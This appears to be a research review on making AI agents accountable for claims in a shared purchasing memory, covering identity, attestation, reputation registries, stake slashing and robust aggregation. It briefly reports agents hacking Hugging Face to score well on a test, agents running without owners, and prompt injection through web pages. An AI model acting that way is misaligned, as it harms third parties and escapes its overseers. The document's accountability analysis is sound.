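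*Operator verification* establishes who is behind the identifier. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, launched the Agent Name Service for this purpose in November 2026. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, compares the service with the internet's domain name system, which, with security certificates, helps people find out who runs a website. Lopez notes that the domain name system does this imperfectly. For the purchasing memory, a signed contract with each firm would be stronger evidence than a registered name.

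*Attestation* is evidence of which software is running. Typically, a protected part of a computer's processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. C's firm can compare this fingerprint with that of an approved version. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm mathematically that a configuration matches, without revealing its contents.

Attestation makes unannounced changes detectable, but a matching fingerprint doesn't mean the program is accurate or honest. Attestation also covers only what runs on the protected machine. If A's operator rents its model from another company, A's computer can attest to the instructions and tools, but the model's provider would have to attest to the model. The firms would also be relying on the chip maker as their authority, as Douceur's argument implies.

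### ERC-8004 and its first months

ERC-8004 is a standard for finding and judging agents through public blockchains. Its specification, on Ethereum's standards site, describes three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators that run the job again and lose a deposit if they cheat. The standard leaves the rules for these deposits to others.

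Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so an operator could sell an agent's name together with its good ratings. According to the specification, Sybil attacks can also inflate the reputation of fake agents. The specification leaves this problem to outside services, which can choose whose ratings to count.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how people used the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. It found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings, but few signs of real use.

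| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

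The last row explains much of the rest. *N* in the earlier condition is a few cents or less, so no penalty that works through these scores can deter a lie worth more than that. The registry forbids owners and their representatives from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this with a second account. On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts that hold agents own 58.5% of the agents.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Clients use the same field to report different things, such as a service's uptime or the share of tasks it completed, so averaging the numbers makes little sense. *AgentValve* cites a finding that more than 98% of the ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a threshold of 90 on each of the three blockchains.

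The Validation Registry might have supplied better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks. The results therefore apply to open ratings with almost free identities, not to the full design. They closely match what one would expect from Douceur's argument when no authority controls identities. If the purchasing memory used ERC-8004, it should accept ratings only from member firms and only for orders that took place.

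### Choosing the target

The firms can penalize the running copy of an agent (the *instance*), its configuration, its operator, the developer of its model, or the website where it got the claim.

| Target | What a penalty can achieve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Stops a copy that someone has hijacked or whose memory is corrupted | The operator can start an identical copy within seconds |
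| Configuration | Warns readers about every copy with the same weakness | A small change can disguise it unless the software is attested |
| Operator | Costs money or access, and gives someone a reason to fix the agent | The operator may hide behind a new company, or have had little control over the error |
| Developer | Gets a fault corrected that many operators share | The developer may not belong to the memory, and a few developers supply most agents |
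| Website | Warns every agent that might read it | Its owner never agreed to the rules and can move to a new address |

Several of these can apply to the same error, because lowering a score and charging money serve different purposes. A score should be attached to whatever predicts the next error. Whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply should pay the charge. The firms should add up each operator's charges across all its agents, so that splitting one agent into ten doesn't multiply the errors an operator can make before it loses access.

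If A alone misread the maker's table, the firms would lower the score of A's configuration and charge A's operator. If agents at five firms misread the same column because they run on the same model, the developer is largely at fault. The firms could report the problem and trust that model less with such tables. Charging the developer would be difficult, and excluding its models might be worse. Most agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, according to an index of agent products that Hu and colleagues cite, so a ban on one family could stop many agents from contributing to the memory.

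If A copied a reseller's page, the firms should trust the page less but still charge A's operator because A didn't open the linked data sheet. Otherwise operators could excuse any careless agent by blaming a website. If someone instead hid instructions in the page that made A write a false entry, the firms should suspend the instance, clean its memory, and charge the operator only if it had neglected precautions that the members had agreed on.

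Courts also look for someone who can pay. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, an advocacy group, describes California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. About 700 of the company's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to score well on a test. California could sue because the agents had a known owner. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

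Both the lawsuit and the bill concern break-ins. A wrong figure in a shared memory is a less clear-cut harm, since C's firm chose to rely on it without checking. The firms could avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in the membership contract that each operator is liable for errors in its agents' entries, up to a fixed amount. The contract wouldn't bind outsiders, such as a customer injured when the valve failed.

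**Agents without an owner.** An agent could in principle pay for its own server and keep running after its operator disappeared. Sources disagree on whether this has happened. Hu and colleagues refer to agents on blockchains that already reproduce and control their own funds. Lopez writes that nobody has documented an agent that copies itself to a rented server with money only it controls. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since an agent can control its own funds while someone still knows who launched it.

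Hu and colleagues describe one proposed remedy, a plan by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which are companies that AI systems run but people own. Such a company could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, so a court would have assets to take. This would need new law and would help only with agents that someone had placed in such a company.

A shared memory has a simpler option because it controls who may write to it. It can keep entries from agents without a verified operator in a separate area, where other agents may read them as leads but may not place orders based on them. If an ownerless agent reports that a valve's rating has dropped to 300 °C, C can check the data sheet. The agents can therefore benefit from the report even if there is nobody to penalize for a false one.

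## Deposits that a source forfeits for false claims

A stake can deter lies even where new names are easy to get, because an operator can't escape a penalty by renaming its agent if the firms already hold its money. Blockchain developers use the word *slashing* for taking part or all of a stake under a fixed rule. Slashing works best on Ethereum, whose software can prove an offence from signatures alone. A false valve rating can't be proved that way, so the firms would need larger deposits, and honest sources would sometimes lose theirs.

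### Slashing validators for contradicting themselves

Ethereum relies on *validators*, members who deposit its currency, ether (ETH), and run software that proposes and votes on new blocks of transactions. The standard deposit is 32 ETH. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, on Ethereum's website, lists three offences:

- signing two different blocks for the same slot, the short interval in which the network adds one block
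- voting for two candidates for the same block
- casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to rewriting history

In each case the evidence is a pair of messages, signed by the same validator, that the rules don't allow together. Every other validator's software can check the pair without any information about the outside world.

The offender first loses 1/4,096 of its balance under Ethereum's current specification, or about 0.0078 ETH out of 32. The network then removes it over 36 days. Halfway through, it may also have to pay a *correlation penalty*. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, gives the formula as

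min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

where *B* is the offender's balance, *S* is the combined balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and *T* is the total stake in the network.

| Share of all stake slashed in that period | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

An isolated contradiction is probably a mistake, but many at once could be an attack on the record of past transactions.

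Most validators that lose stake seem to be careless rather than hostile. According to eth2book, nearly every slashing so far happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes how 39 validators lost stake this way on 10 September 2025, after a maintenance mistake by the company Ankr. If each held 32 ETH, their initial penalties totaled 0.3 ETH, compared with 39 ETH under the rules before an upgrade earlier that year. In a note on slashing under that upgrade, mikeneuder argued that penalties should be high for critical attacks, but not so high that they discourage useful participation.

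A shared memory could copy this rule only in a narrow form. If A signs an entry in March giving 400 °C and another in May giving 300 °C, the two contradict each other, but the later one may be a correction. Slashing A for this would discourage sources from correcting their entries. The firms could instead number the versions of each entry and slash a source that signs two different texts as version 1. This would stop A from showing 400 °C to C and 300 °C to an inspector, but A could still tell everyone 400 °C without penalty.

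### Faults that code cannot check

Eigen Labs developed EigenLayer, a system that lets people put their staked ETH behind other services as well as Ethereum. It sorts faults by who can establish them. The last column applies its categories to the purchasing memory:

| Fault | Who can establish it | Eigen Labs' example | In the purchasing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Code | Signing two conflicting blocks | Two texts signed as version 1 |
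| Intersubjective | Any reasonable observer | A price report far from the market price | A rating that contradicts the maker's data sheet |
| Non-attributable | Only the victim | Leaking a secret that several computers held jointly | A false figure that A gave B in an unlogged message |
| Subjective | Nobody, because observers differ | The best restaurant in New York | The valve maker with the best service |

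A program on a blockchain has no access to market prices unless someone supplies them, so it can't detect that a report valuing one bitcoin at one dollar is wrong, even though the error is obvious to people. The valve rating is the same kind of claim. Anyone who opens the data sheet can see the error, but the slashing program has to rely on what someone reports to it.

One common solution is to take the deposit of any source that disagrees with the majority, and another is to let a committee decide. Eigen Labs objects that either method can punish an honest minority. Under the first method, the two agents that were right would lose their deposits because the other five entered 400 °C.

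Eigen Labs proposes *slashing by forking* for cases where most of the stakers are corrupt. A challenger posts a bond and creates a new version of the token in which the offenders own nothing. Users then choose which version to accept, and if they choose the new one, the offenders' old tokens lose their value. Eigen Labs calls this a "last-resort nuclear option" and had implemented it only partly when it launched the token. It would be impractical for a dispute over a single valve, because every member would have to choose a version each time. But if a dishonest majority took over the purchasing memory, the other firms could copy its records and start a new one without that majority.

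### How large the deposit must be

Like any other penalty, a deposit *D* deters a lie only if *pD* exceeds the gain *g*. Here *p* is the chance that the firms discover the lie, trace it to its source and convict the source before they return the deposit. The condition for the deposit is therefore

*D* > *g*/*p*.

The figures here and in the calculations that follow are illustrative. If a lie earns $100 and the probability *p* that the source forfeits its deposit is 30%, the deposit must exceed $333. This value of *p* is not especially pessimistic. If the firms discover half of all lies, trace 67% of those to the right source and convict in 90% of the traced cases, *p* is about 30% (0.5 × 0.67 × 0.9).

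The economist Gary Becker used the same reasoning in a 1968 article on crime. In his model, an offender weighs the gain against the probability and severity of punishment, so a community can spend less on detection if it raises its fines. By this logic, the firms could convict only one liar in a thousand if they demanded deposits of $100,000, but few sources could pay that much, and one wrongful conviction could ruin an honest firm.

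*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, adapts the formula to different kinds of checks and to colluding agents. It considers output that has the right format but the wrong meaning, which is how a false valve rating would look. Its detection rates are assumptions, not measurements:

| Check | Assumed chance of detection | Deposit needed for a gain of $100 |
|---|---|---|
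| Comparing fingerprints of the data | About 0 | No deposit is large enough |
| Repeating the task with other agents | 33–67% | $149–303 |
| Human review | 70–90% | $111–143 |

The gain may be even harder to estimate than the chance of detection, because an attacker might profit somewhere the firms can't see, for example by betting that a competitor's share price will fall. Eigen Labs therefore suggests basing the deposit on the harm to users. If the system can take enough from the offenders to compensate every victim in full, no honest user loses money, whatever the attacker's motive. But the harm to C includes the production it lost when the valve failed. A may have lied for a $100 commission while causing $20,000 of damage, and few sources would deposit $20,000 to share a temperature rating.

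### The cost to honest sources

Honest sources also lose deposits. Suppose 2% of an honest source's claims are wrong, and the firms catch and punish these errors at the same 30% rate as lies. Suppose they also wrongly punish 1% of true claims. The source's expected loss per claim is then

$333 × (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.01) = $5.27.

The source would lose a deposit about once every 63 claims, and it would have an 80% chance of losing at least one in its first 100 claims. It does better to leave unless it earns more than about $5.30 per claim after its other costs. A source that profits when others believe it, such as a valve seller, can bear the loss more easily. A memory that takes deposits but pays nothing for good entries may therefore drive away the contributors with the least to gain from being believed.

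The general formula shows what would help. Let *e* be the share of honest errors and *f* the share of true claims that the firms wrongly punish. With the smallest deposit that deters a lie, *g*/*p*, an honest source's expected loss per claim is

*g* × [*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*/*p*].

| Change from the original example | Deposit | Honest source's loss per claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $333 | $5.27 |
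| Chance of conviction rises from 30% to 60% | $167 | $3.63 |
| Wrongful punishment falls from 1% to 0.1% | $333 | $2.33 |
| Honest errors fall from 2% to 1% | $333 | $4.30 |
| Gain from a lie falls from $100 to $20 | $67 | $1.05 |

Better detection doesn't reduce the cost of honest errors, because the firms catch more of them but take a smaller deposit each time. Reducing wrongful punishment of true claims helps more, because true claims are much more common than false ones. The firms can also limit how much a source can earn by lying, for instance by requiring a second source for large orders.

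Locking up money also has a cost. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns fees while it stays honest but can cheat and start again under a new identity. An agent that cheats loses its deposit once, whereas an honest agent keeps its deposit locked up in every period. Suppose the money could earn 6% a year elsewhere and the agent discounts future income at 5% a year. Each dollar deposited then costs an honest agent 0.06/0.05 = $1.20 over its whole future, which is more than the dollar it would lose by cheating. A larger deposit can therefore make cheating more attractive to an agent with a valuable reputation. The firms could largely avoid this problem by paying interest on the deposits.

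### Challenge periods

The firms can't keep a deposit forever, so they need a challenge period like UMA's. If A gets its deposit back after 30 days and the valve fails after four months, A has no deposit left to forfeit.

A longer period ties up more money. Suppose A writes ten entries a day and deposits $333 on each for 30 days, so that it has 300 deposits outstanding, worth about $100,000. If half of the undiscovered lies are found every 30 days, extending the period to 90 days raises the share found from 50% to 87.5%. The deposit per entry can then fall to $190, but A has 900 deposits outstanding, worth $171,000.

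A single deposit that covered many entries would be cheaper but would deter lying less. With one deposit of $333, A could gain $1,000 from ten lies worth $100 each and lose at most $333.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe a challenge procedure for agents that break rules:

1. The agent's provider registers a promise that code can check, such as "email only the people on this list", and deposits a reserve.
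2. As the agent works, software logs its actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the log.
3. A user who suspects a violation files a challenge and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, or if the log doesn't match the fingerprints, the provider loses.
5. Otherwise the verifier runs the check. If it finds a violation, the user gets a fixed payout and the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

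The deadline in step 4 would be useful in a shared memory, where B's firm might otherwise refuse to show what B had read. The check in step 5 is less reliable. In tests on three benchmarks, it flagged 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the others. It caught more than 90% of successful attacks with hidden instructions, but only 16% to 19% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke their employer's rules. Many of those rules depended on whether a customer had agreed to something in conversation, which code can't easily check. When Hua and colleagues made the agents record such consent in a fixed format, detection in the customer-service runs rose to about 60%.

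### Paying challengers

Someone has to look for false claims. On Ethereum, validators' software can search the messages automatically, and one honest searcher is enough. The reward for a report is small, because a larger one would encourage false reports, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The code also provides for a separate reward for whoever finds the evidence, but Ethereum doesn't use it because the validator that adds a report to a block could present it as its own, according to eth2book.

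Checking valve ratings takes more work. If opening a data sheet costs 5 cents and 4% of entries are wrong, a challenger spends $1.25 for each error it finds, so a modest reward is enough. But if the deposits work and only one entry in 10,000 is false, finding it costs $500, which is more than the deposit. Challengers would stop checking, and lying would become profitable again. The firms would have to pay for random checks even when they find nothing, or plant some false entries and reward challengers for spotting them.

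A large reward for challengers also lets a liar recover part of its deposit. If successful challengers receive half of the deposit, A's operator can use a second account to challenge A's entry as soon as discovery seems likely. A then loses only half, so the firms have to double the deposit to $667. An honest source has no reason to challenge itself, so its expected loss doubles to about $10.50 per claim. Hua and colleagues point out that a provider in the insurance scheme could provoke violations in its own sessions and drain the reserve before real users file their claims.

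Bonds are meant to discourage malicious challenges. Suppose a successful challenger receives half of a $333 deposit and the verifier upholds 6.7% of challenges to true claims. A $12 bond would then make it unprofitable to challenge true claims at random. But if challengers can run the verifier's check beforehand, they will challenge only the true claims that it gets wrong, and no bond will stop them because they know they will win. A competitor may also accept losing a bond if the dispute keeps a correct entry out of use for a few days. The firms could reduce this incentive by keeping a disputed entry visible, with a warning, until someone decides the case.

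### Poor sources and rich ones

A deposit can't deter a lie that earns more than *p* times the most the source can deposit, where *p* is the chance that the source forfeits the deposit for lying. If a small firm can deposit only $100 and *p* is 30%, the deposit deters only lies worth less than $30. A deposit also stops deterring lies once the source expects to lose it anyway. A source that knows a challenge will succeed next week can keep lying until then without forfeiting any more.

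Deposits favour rich sources. A large valve maker could easily afford a flat deposit of $333 per claim, but the same deposit might stop a two-person laboratory from reporting that it has found the valve leaking at 350 °C. The deposit may also be too small to deter the maker, which could gain much more from a lie. If a false rating would bring it $50,000 in sales, the deposit would have to exceed $167,000.

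Insurance is one way to help sources with little money. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a system in which an underwriter reviews an agent's job and the agent locks up collateral, which it can lose for failures such as an unauthorised transfer. An insurer could similarly back the laboratory's claims and charge a premium based on the laboratory's record. The firms could also accept a small deposit and show the amount beside the entry, so that C knows not to rely on a $100 deposit for a $20,000 order.

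### Slashing the auditors

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, apply slashing to the people and programs that check a language model's reasoning. The system splits the reasoning into steps, and several auditors vote on whether each step is correct. Each human auditor has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which rises after a correct vote and falls after a wrong one. The chance of losing stake for a wrong vote is

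*p*ₘᵢₙ + (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)(1 − *r*).

In an example from Huang and colleagues, an auditor with a perfect reputation has a 20% chance of being slashed for a wrong vote, and one with a reputation of zero has a 50% chance. A correct vote earns 6 units, and each slashing loses the auditor 8. At the 50% rate, an honest auditor that is wrong 30% of the time still earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote on average, while an auditor that always votes wrongly loses 0.5 × 8 = 4. Huang and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, honest auditors almost certainly make a profit over many votes and malicious ones make a loss.

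The proof doesn't cover an auditor that approves everything without reading it. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct, so its votes would usually be right. With the payments in their example, it would earn between 3 and 4.5 units per vote even with a reputation of zero, at least as much as the honest auditor. They recognise this problem and propose planting steps with known errors, but they would have to plant many of them or raise the penalty.

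TRUST's rule is more lenient towards auditors with good reputations, but a shared memory may need to be stricter with trusted sources. TRUST can be lenient about a good auditor's occasional mistake because it scores every vote. In the earlier example, readers of a shared memory checked a trusted source's entries only a fifth as often as a newcomer's. If the errors they found also cost the trusted source its stake only two-fifths as often, its expected penalty per false claim would be 12.5 times smaller than the newcomer's. TRUST's rule would therefore suit the people who judge disputes about the valve better than it would suit A.

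### Letting a source say it doesn't know

*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) describes a market where agents complete tasks in several steps. To avoid penalizing honest agents, it lets an agent decline a task outside its field without penalty and pays it a small fee for having looked at the task. The version for a live blockchain lets agents decline at most 40% of their tasks, so that they can't collect these fees without working.

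The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure an agent has to be before it answers. If an agent gains *w* for a right answer, loses *L* for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, it should answer only if its confidence exceeds *L*/(*w* + *L*). In Zhao's simulation, *w* is 1, *L* is 0.6 and declining earns 0.08, which puts the threshold at 42.5%. The threshold for a shared memory should be higher. To keep sources from contributing unless they are at least 90% sure, the expected penalty for an error has to be nine times the reward for a correct entry. Some of the contributions that deposits discourage are therefore ones that the memory does not need.

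As its other safeguard, SYLVA has at least three other agents repeat a disputed step before it slashes anyone. Each agent signs a fingerprint of the input it received, so the agents repeating its step can work from the same input. If they produce the same output as the original agent, the system looks for the fault in an earlier step. These safeguards reduced false penalties by a factor of 6.8 to 10.8 compared with blaming every agent in a failed task. Repeating B's step would probably clear B, because other agents given A's entry might also have written 400 °C. That is fair if B only had to paraphrase the entry, but unfair if B should have opened the data sheet and the other agents also failed to open it.

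Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose having authorised regulators arbitrate first, after which a program slashes the stake.

### Sources that have lost deposits

Live systems take money from sources whose answers a vote declares false. In UMA's oracle, the side that loses a dispute forfeits its bond, but the minerals vote showed that the winning answer can be false.

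EigenLayer has made slashing available to many more services. Each service defines its own slashing conditions, and its operators choose whether to accept them, according to EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet*. EigenLayer had more than 190 services and 80,000 stakers when slashing began in 2025, The Defiant reported in *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*. At least one service, mev-commit, did not turn on slashing at that time, so these numbers don't show how many operators risk a penalty.

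*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a case on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents explore problems and build links between fields. On 19 October 2026, one agent claimed that most of these links would remain attached to a single line of work. Other agents challenged the claim three times because its terms were vague. By 21 October, the agent had defined them and agreed to give up the stake if the share was below 50% at the first count with at least 20 links. Four days later, the share was 9 of 79 links, or 11.4%, and the agent gave up the stake.

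The first version of the counting program found 0 out of 79 because of a bug. A required test on nine known links exposed the bug before anyone announced a verdict. Any program that confiscates deposits needs such a test, because a bug could cause many honest sources to lose their deposits at once.

AITRAP's case was unusually easy, since its public log contained everything needed to test the claim. The author also carried out the penalty voluntarily, and Lei, the lead author of the study, belongs to the AITRAP project. Most of the other designs for AI agents have been tried only in simulations or small trials:

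| System | Who can lose money | Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Validators | Signing contradictory messages | Live use, with actual slashings |
| UMA | Proposers, challengers and voters | Losing a dispute, or failing to vote with the majority | Live use, with disputed verdicts |
| AITRAP (Lei and Lei) | Authors of claims | Failing a test agreed in advance | One live case |
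| Agent insurance (Hua and colleagues) | Providers of agents | Breaking a promise that code can check | Three benchmarks and 16 test challenges on a live blockchain |
| TRUST (Huang and colleagues) | Auditors | Voting wrongly | Proofs and simulations of the payments; a trial of audit accuracy with 15 students |
| SYLVA (Zhao) | Agents that do paid work | A faulty step that other agents don't reproduce | Proofs, simulations, 6,543 calls to a live model and 19 transactions on a test network |

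### A deposit on the citation

The firms can make a valve rating easier to judge by changing what the deposit covers. Each entry could name the document it came from and include a fingerprint of it. The deposit would then cover only the claim that the document gives the stated figure. If A cites the maker's data sheet for 400 °C and the sheet gives 300 °C, anyone with a copy can show the mismatch. If this raised the chance of conviction to 90% and cut the chance of wrongful punishment to 0.1%, the deposit needed to deter a $100 lie would fall from $333 to $111. An honest source's expected loss would fall from $5.27 to $2.11 per claim.

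A could still cite a reseller's page that gives 400 °C and keep its deposit, but C would see that the figure came from a reseller and could look for the maker's sheet before ordering. A would also keep its deposit if the maker's sheet were wrong, since A had reported the figure faithfully. Sources with nothing to cite, such as the laboratory with its own test results, could contribute without a deposit as long as the memory marked their claims as unconfirmed.

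## Limiting the influence of bad sources without identifying them

If several laboratories report their own measurements of the valve, C's firm may not need to know which are lying. It can combine their reports using a rule that limits how far a small group can move the result. Many such rules come from federated learning, where they protect a shared model against *Byzantine* participants, which may do anything, including lie and collude.

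### How one participant can ruin an average

Federated learning lets organisations or devices train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Every participant trains a copy on its own data and returns an *update*, a list of changes to the model's numbers. The server then averages the updates and applies the average to the model. Uses include Google's phone keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit ratings for small businesses at the Chinese bank WeBank (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

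The server has no access to the data, so it can't check whether an update came from honest training. Averaging the updates also puts no limit on how far one participant can move the result. Suppose five laboratories measure the temperature at which the valve starts to leak and report 300, 302, 298, 301 and 400 °C. The mean is 320.2 °C, which is 18.2 °C above the highest of the first four reports. The fifth laboratory could have raised the mean to 400 °C by reporting 799 °C.

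Three older rules limit this influence:

- **Median.** Sort the reports and take the middle one, which is 301 °C. As long as fewer than half of the reports are bad, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.
- **Trimmed mean.** Drop the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest. With *k* = 1, this leaves 300, 301 and 302, so the result is again 301 °C. The rule tolerates up to *k* bad reports, and *k* has to be less than half of the total.
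- **Krum.** Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced this rule in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). To withstand *f* bad reports out of *n*, add up the squared distances from each report to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then select the report with the lowest total. Here *n* is 5 and *f* is 1, so two neighbours count. The totals are 2 for 301, 5 for both 300 and 302, 13 for 298, and 19,405 for 400, so Krum selects 301 °C. It requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, which allows one bad report in five or six in fifteen.

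For a model update, the server applies the median or trimmed mean to each number separately, whereas Krum selects one participant's whole update.

All three rules fail if enough laboratories collude. The table replaces honest reports with further reports of 400 °C, keeping *k* and *f* at 1:

| Reports (°C) | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298, 300, 301, 302, 400 | 320.2 | 301 | 301 | 301 |
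| 298, 300, 302, 400, 400 | 340.0 | 302 | 334 | 300 |
| 300, 302, 400, 400, 400 | 360.4 | 400 | 367.3 | 400 |

Three colluders out of five can get their figure accepted under the median and Krum. They can do the same under the trimmed mean by reporting 449 °C instead of 400. A rule that uses only the numbers can't prevent this, because three liars who agree look the same as three honest laboratories that disagree with two mistaken ones. These rules therefore don't protect against a Sybil attack that creates a majority.

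### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Researchers have since found ways around these rules. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a common benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences, because researchers had often tested each new defence separately against only a few attacks. They report that rules such as the median and Krum can counter simple attacks, like sending random noise or reversing an update's sign. More recent attacks, however, imitate honest updates.

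An attack called *A Little Is Enough* exploits the natural spread of honest reports. Suppose 38 honest laboratories report an average of 300 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and 12 colluding laboratories all report 303.4 °C. About 14 of the honest laboratories will report more than that by chance, so 26 of the 50 reports will be at or above 303.4 °C, and the median will be the colluders' figure. None of their reports looks suspicious. An error of 3.4 °C may not matter for a single measurement, but model training takes many rounds, and the attackers can shift the result in the same direction in each one.

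*Inner product manipulation* exploits the fact that many robust rules keep the result within a certain distance of the honest average but don't ensure that it points in the same direction. If the honest average is a small step forward, a result only a short distance away can be a step backward.

Small errors add up in large models. If attackers can shift each of a million numbers by 0.01, the total shift is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that tightly limits the overall error and runs fast enough for large neural networks. In experiments, it stopped many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Such a rule matters less for a purchasing memory, since a valve's temperature limit is a single number.

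### Honest participants who look malicious

The fifth laboratory may have reported 400 °C because it tested the valve with dry air instead of steam. Its report would then be honest and useful to a firm with a hot-air line, but taking the median would discard it just as it would a lie. In federated learning, a hospital that treats a rare disease may send equally unusual updates. A server that uses Krum will seldom select them, and the shared model may never learn to recognise the disease.

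Ignoring a report in one calculation does limited harm, but taking its source's deposit would be much worse, for the reason Eigen Labs gave against penalizing minorities.

Variety among honest participants also makes an attacker's updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust rules, includes several ways to reduce this variety before applying a rule. *Nearest-neighbour mixing* replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. *Bucketing* averages small random groups of updates, and *clipping* shortens unusually large ones. These steps make the honest updates more alike, but they can also dilute the hospital's contribution.

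Another approach is to compare participants with something trusted instead of with one another. In *FLTrust* (2021), Cao, Fang and colleagues give the server a small set of data that it knows to be clean. The server uses this set to train its own update, *g*₀, in every round, and then handles each participant's update *g*ᵢ as follows:

1. Calculate the cosine of the angle between *g*ᵢ and *g*₀, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
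2. Use this cosine as the participant's trust score, replacing negative values with zero.
3. Rescale *g*ᵢ to the length of *g*₀.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

An update at an angle of 60° to the server's gets a weight of 0.5, and one pointing the opposite way gets a weight of 0. Making an update a hundred times as long doesn't increase its influence. Colluders also can't take control just by outnumbering the others, because the server compares each update with its own rather than with the majority's. But the result depends heavily on the trusted data. If the data include no cases of the rare disease, the hospital's update may still get a low weight.

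The purchasing firms could use ratings they have checked against data sheets as their trusted data, but this would protect them less well. FLTrust compares the reference with the update that a participant wants to add, whereas a correct entry about one valve is weak evidence that the same source is telling the truth about another.

### Payments that make honesty pay among competitors

The firms that share a memory may also compete with one another. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) studies participants that want a good model for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. Without payments, they do best by distorting their updates so strongly that nobody learns much. The paper proposes charging participants more the further their updates are from the others', and dividing the money among them.

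A simplified version with the five laboratories shows why this can work. Suppose the firms use the mean, and one laboratory adds *b* degrees to its honest measurement. This raises the mean by *b*/5 and each rival's expected squared error by *b*²/25. The liar knows *b*, so it can correct its own copy of the result. If it gains *λ* for each unit of squared error it causes, its four rivals' errors are worth

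4*λb*²/25 = 0.16*λb*².

Suppose each laboratory now pays a charge of *C* times the squared distance between its report and the average of the other four. Calculating this charge doesn't require deciding whether a particular report was a lie. The lie raises the liar's expected charge by *Cb*², so lying loses money if *C* exceeds 0.16*λ*, whatever the size of the lie. (The threshold is slightly higher if the liar receives part of what the others pay.)

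Dorner and colleagues proved that payments can bring learning close to what full cooperation would achieve, both for estimating a mean and for a well-behaved class of training problems. They also tested the payments on a standard federated learning benchmark. However, the laboratory that tested with dry air would pay heavily for an honest report. The payments are also designed for cases where the gain from lying grows with the rivals' error. A valve seller's gain may instead jump once the accepted rating passes the 350 °C that C needs, and one large sale could be worth more than the charge.

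### When the inputs are sentences

Agents usually exchange sentences, which have no mean or median. Software can convert sentences into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, that are close together when the sentences are similar. But "rated to 300 °C" and "rated to 400 °C" are so similar that a rule for detecting outliers could easily count them as agreeing. Designers of agent systems therefore group equivalent answers and count weighted votes, or have models score each answer and combine the scores. The result depends on who supplies the weights or scores.

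Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use confidence as the weight. In their system, CP-WBFT, every agent answers a question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score comes either from the agent's own statement or from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each agent then adopts a connected agent's answer if that agent's confidence is higher than its own, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

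The tests used groups of seven agents, six of them faulty, whereas classical methods for reaching agreement require fewer than a third of the members to be faulty. When all the agents were connected and the system used the probe, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14% to 100%, both in mathematics and in judging whether requests were safe. Self-reported confidence was less effective, raising the share from 70% to 90% in mathematics but only from 26% to 30% in the safety task. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, the safety figure fell from 17% to 4%.

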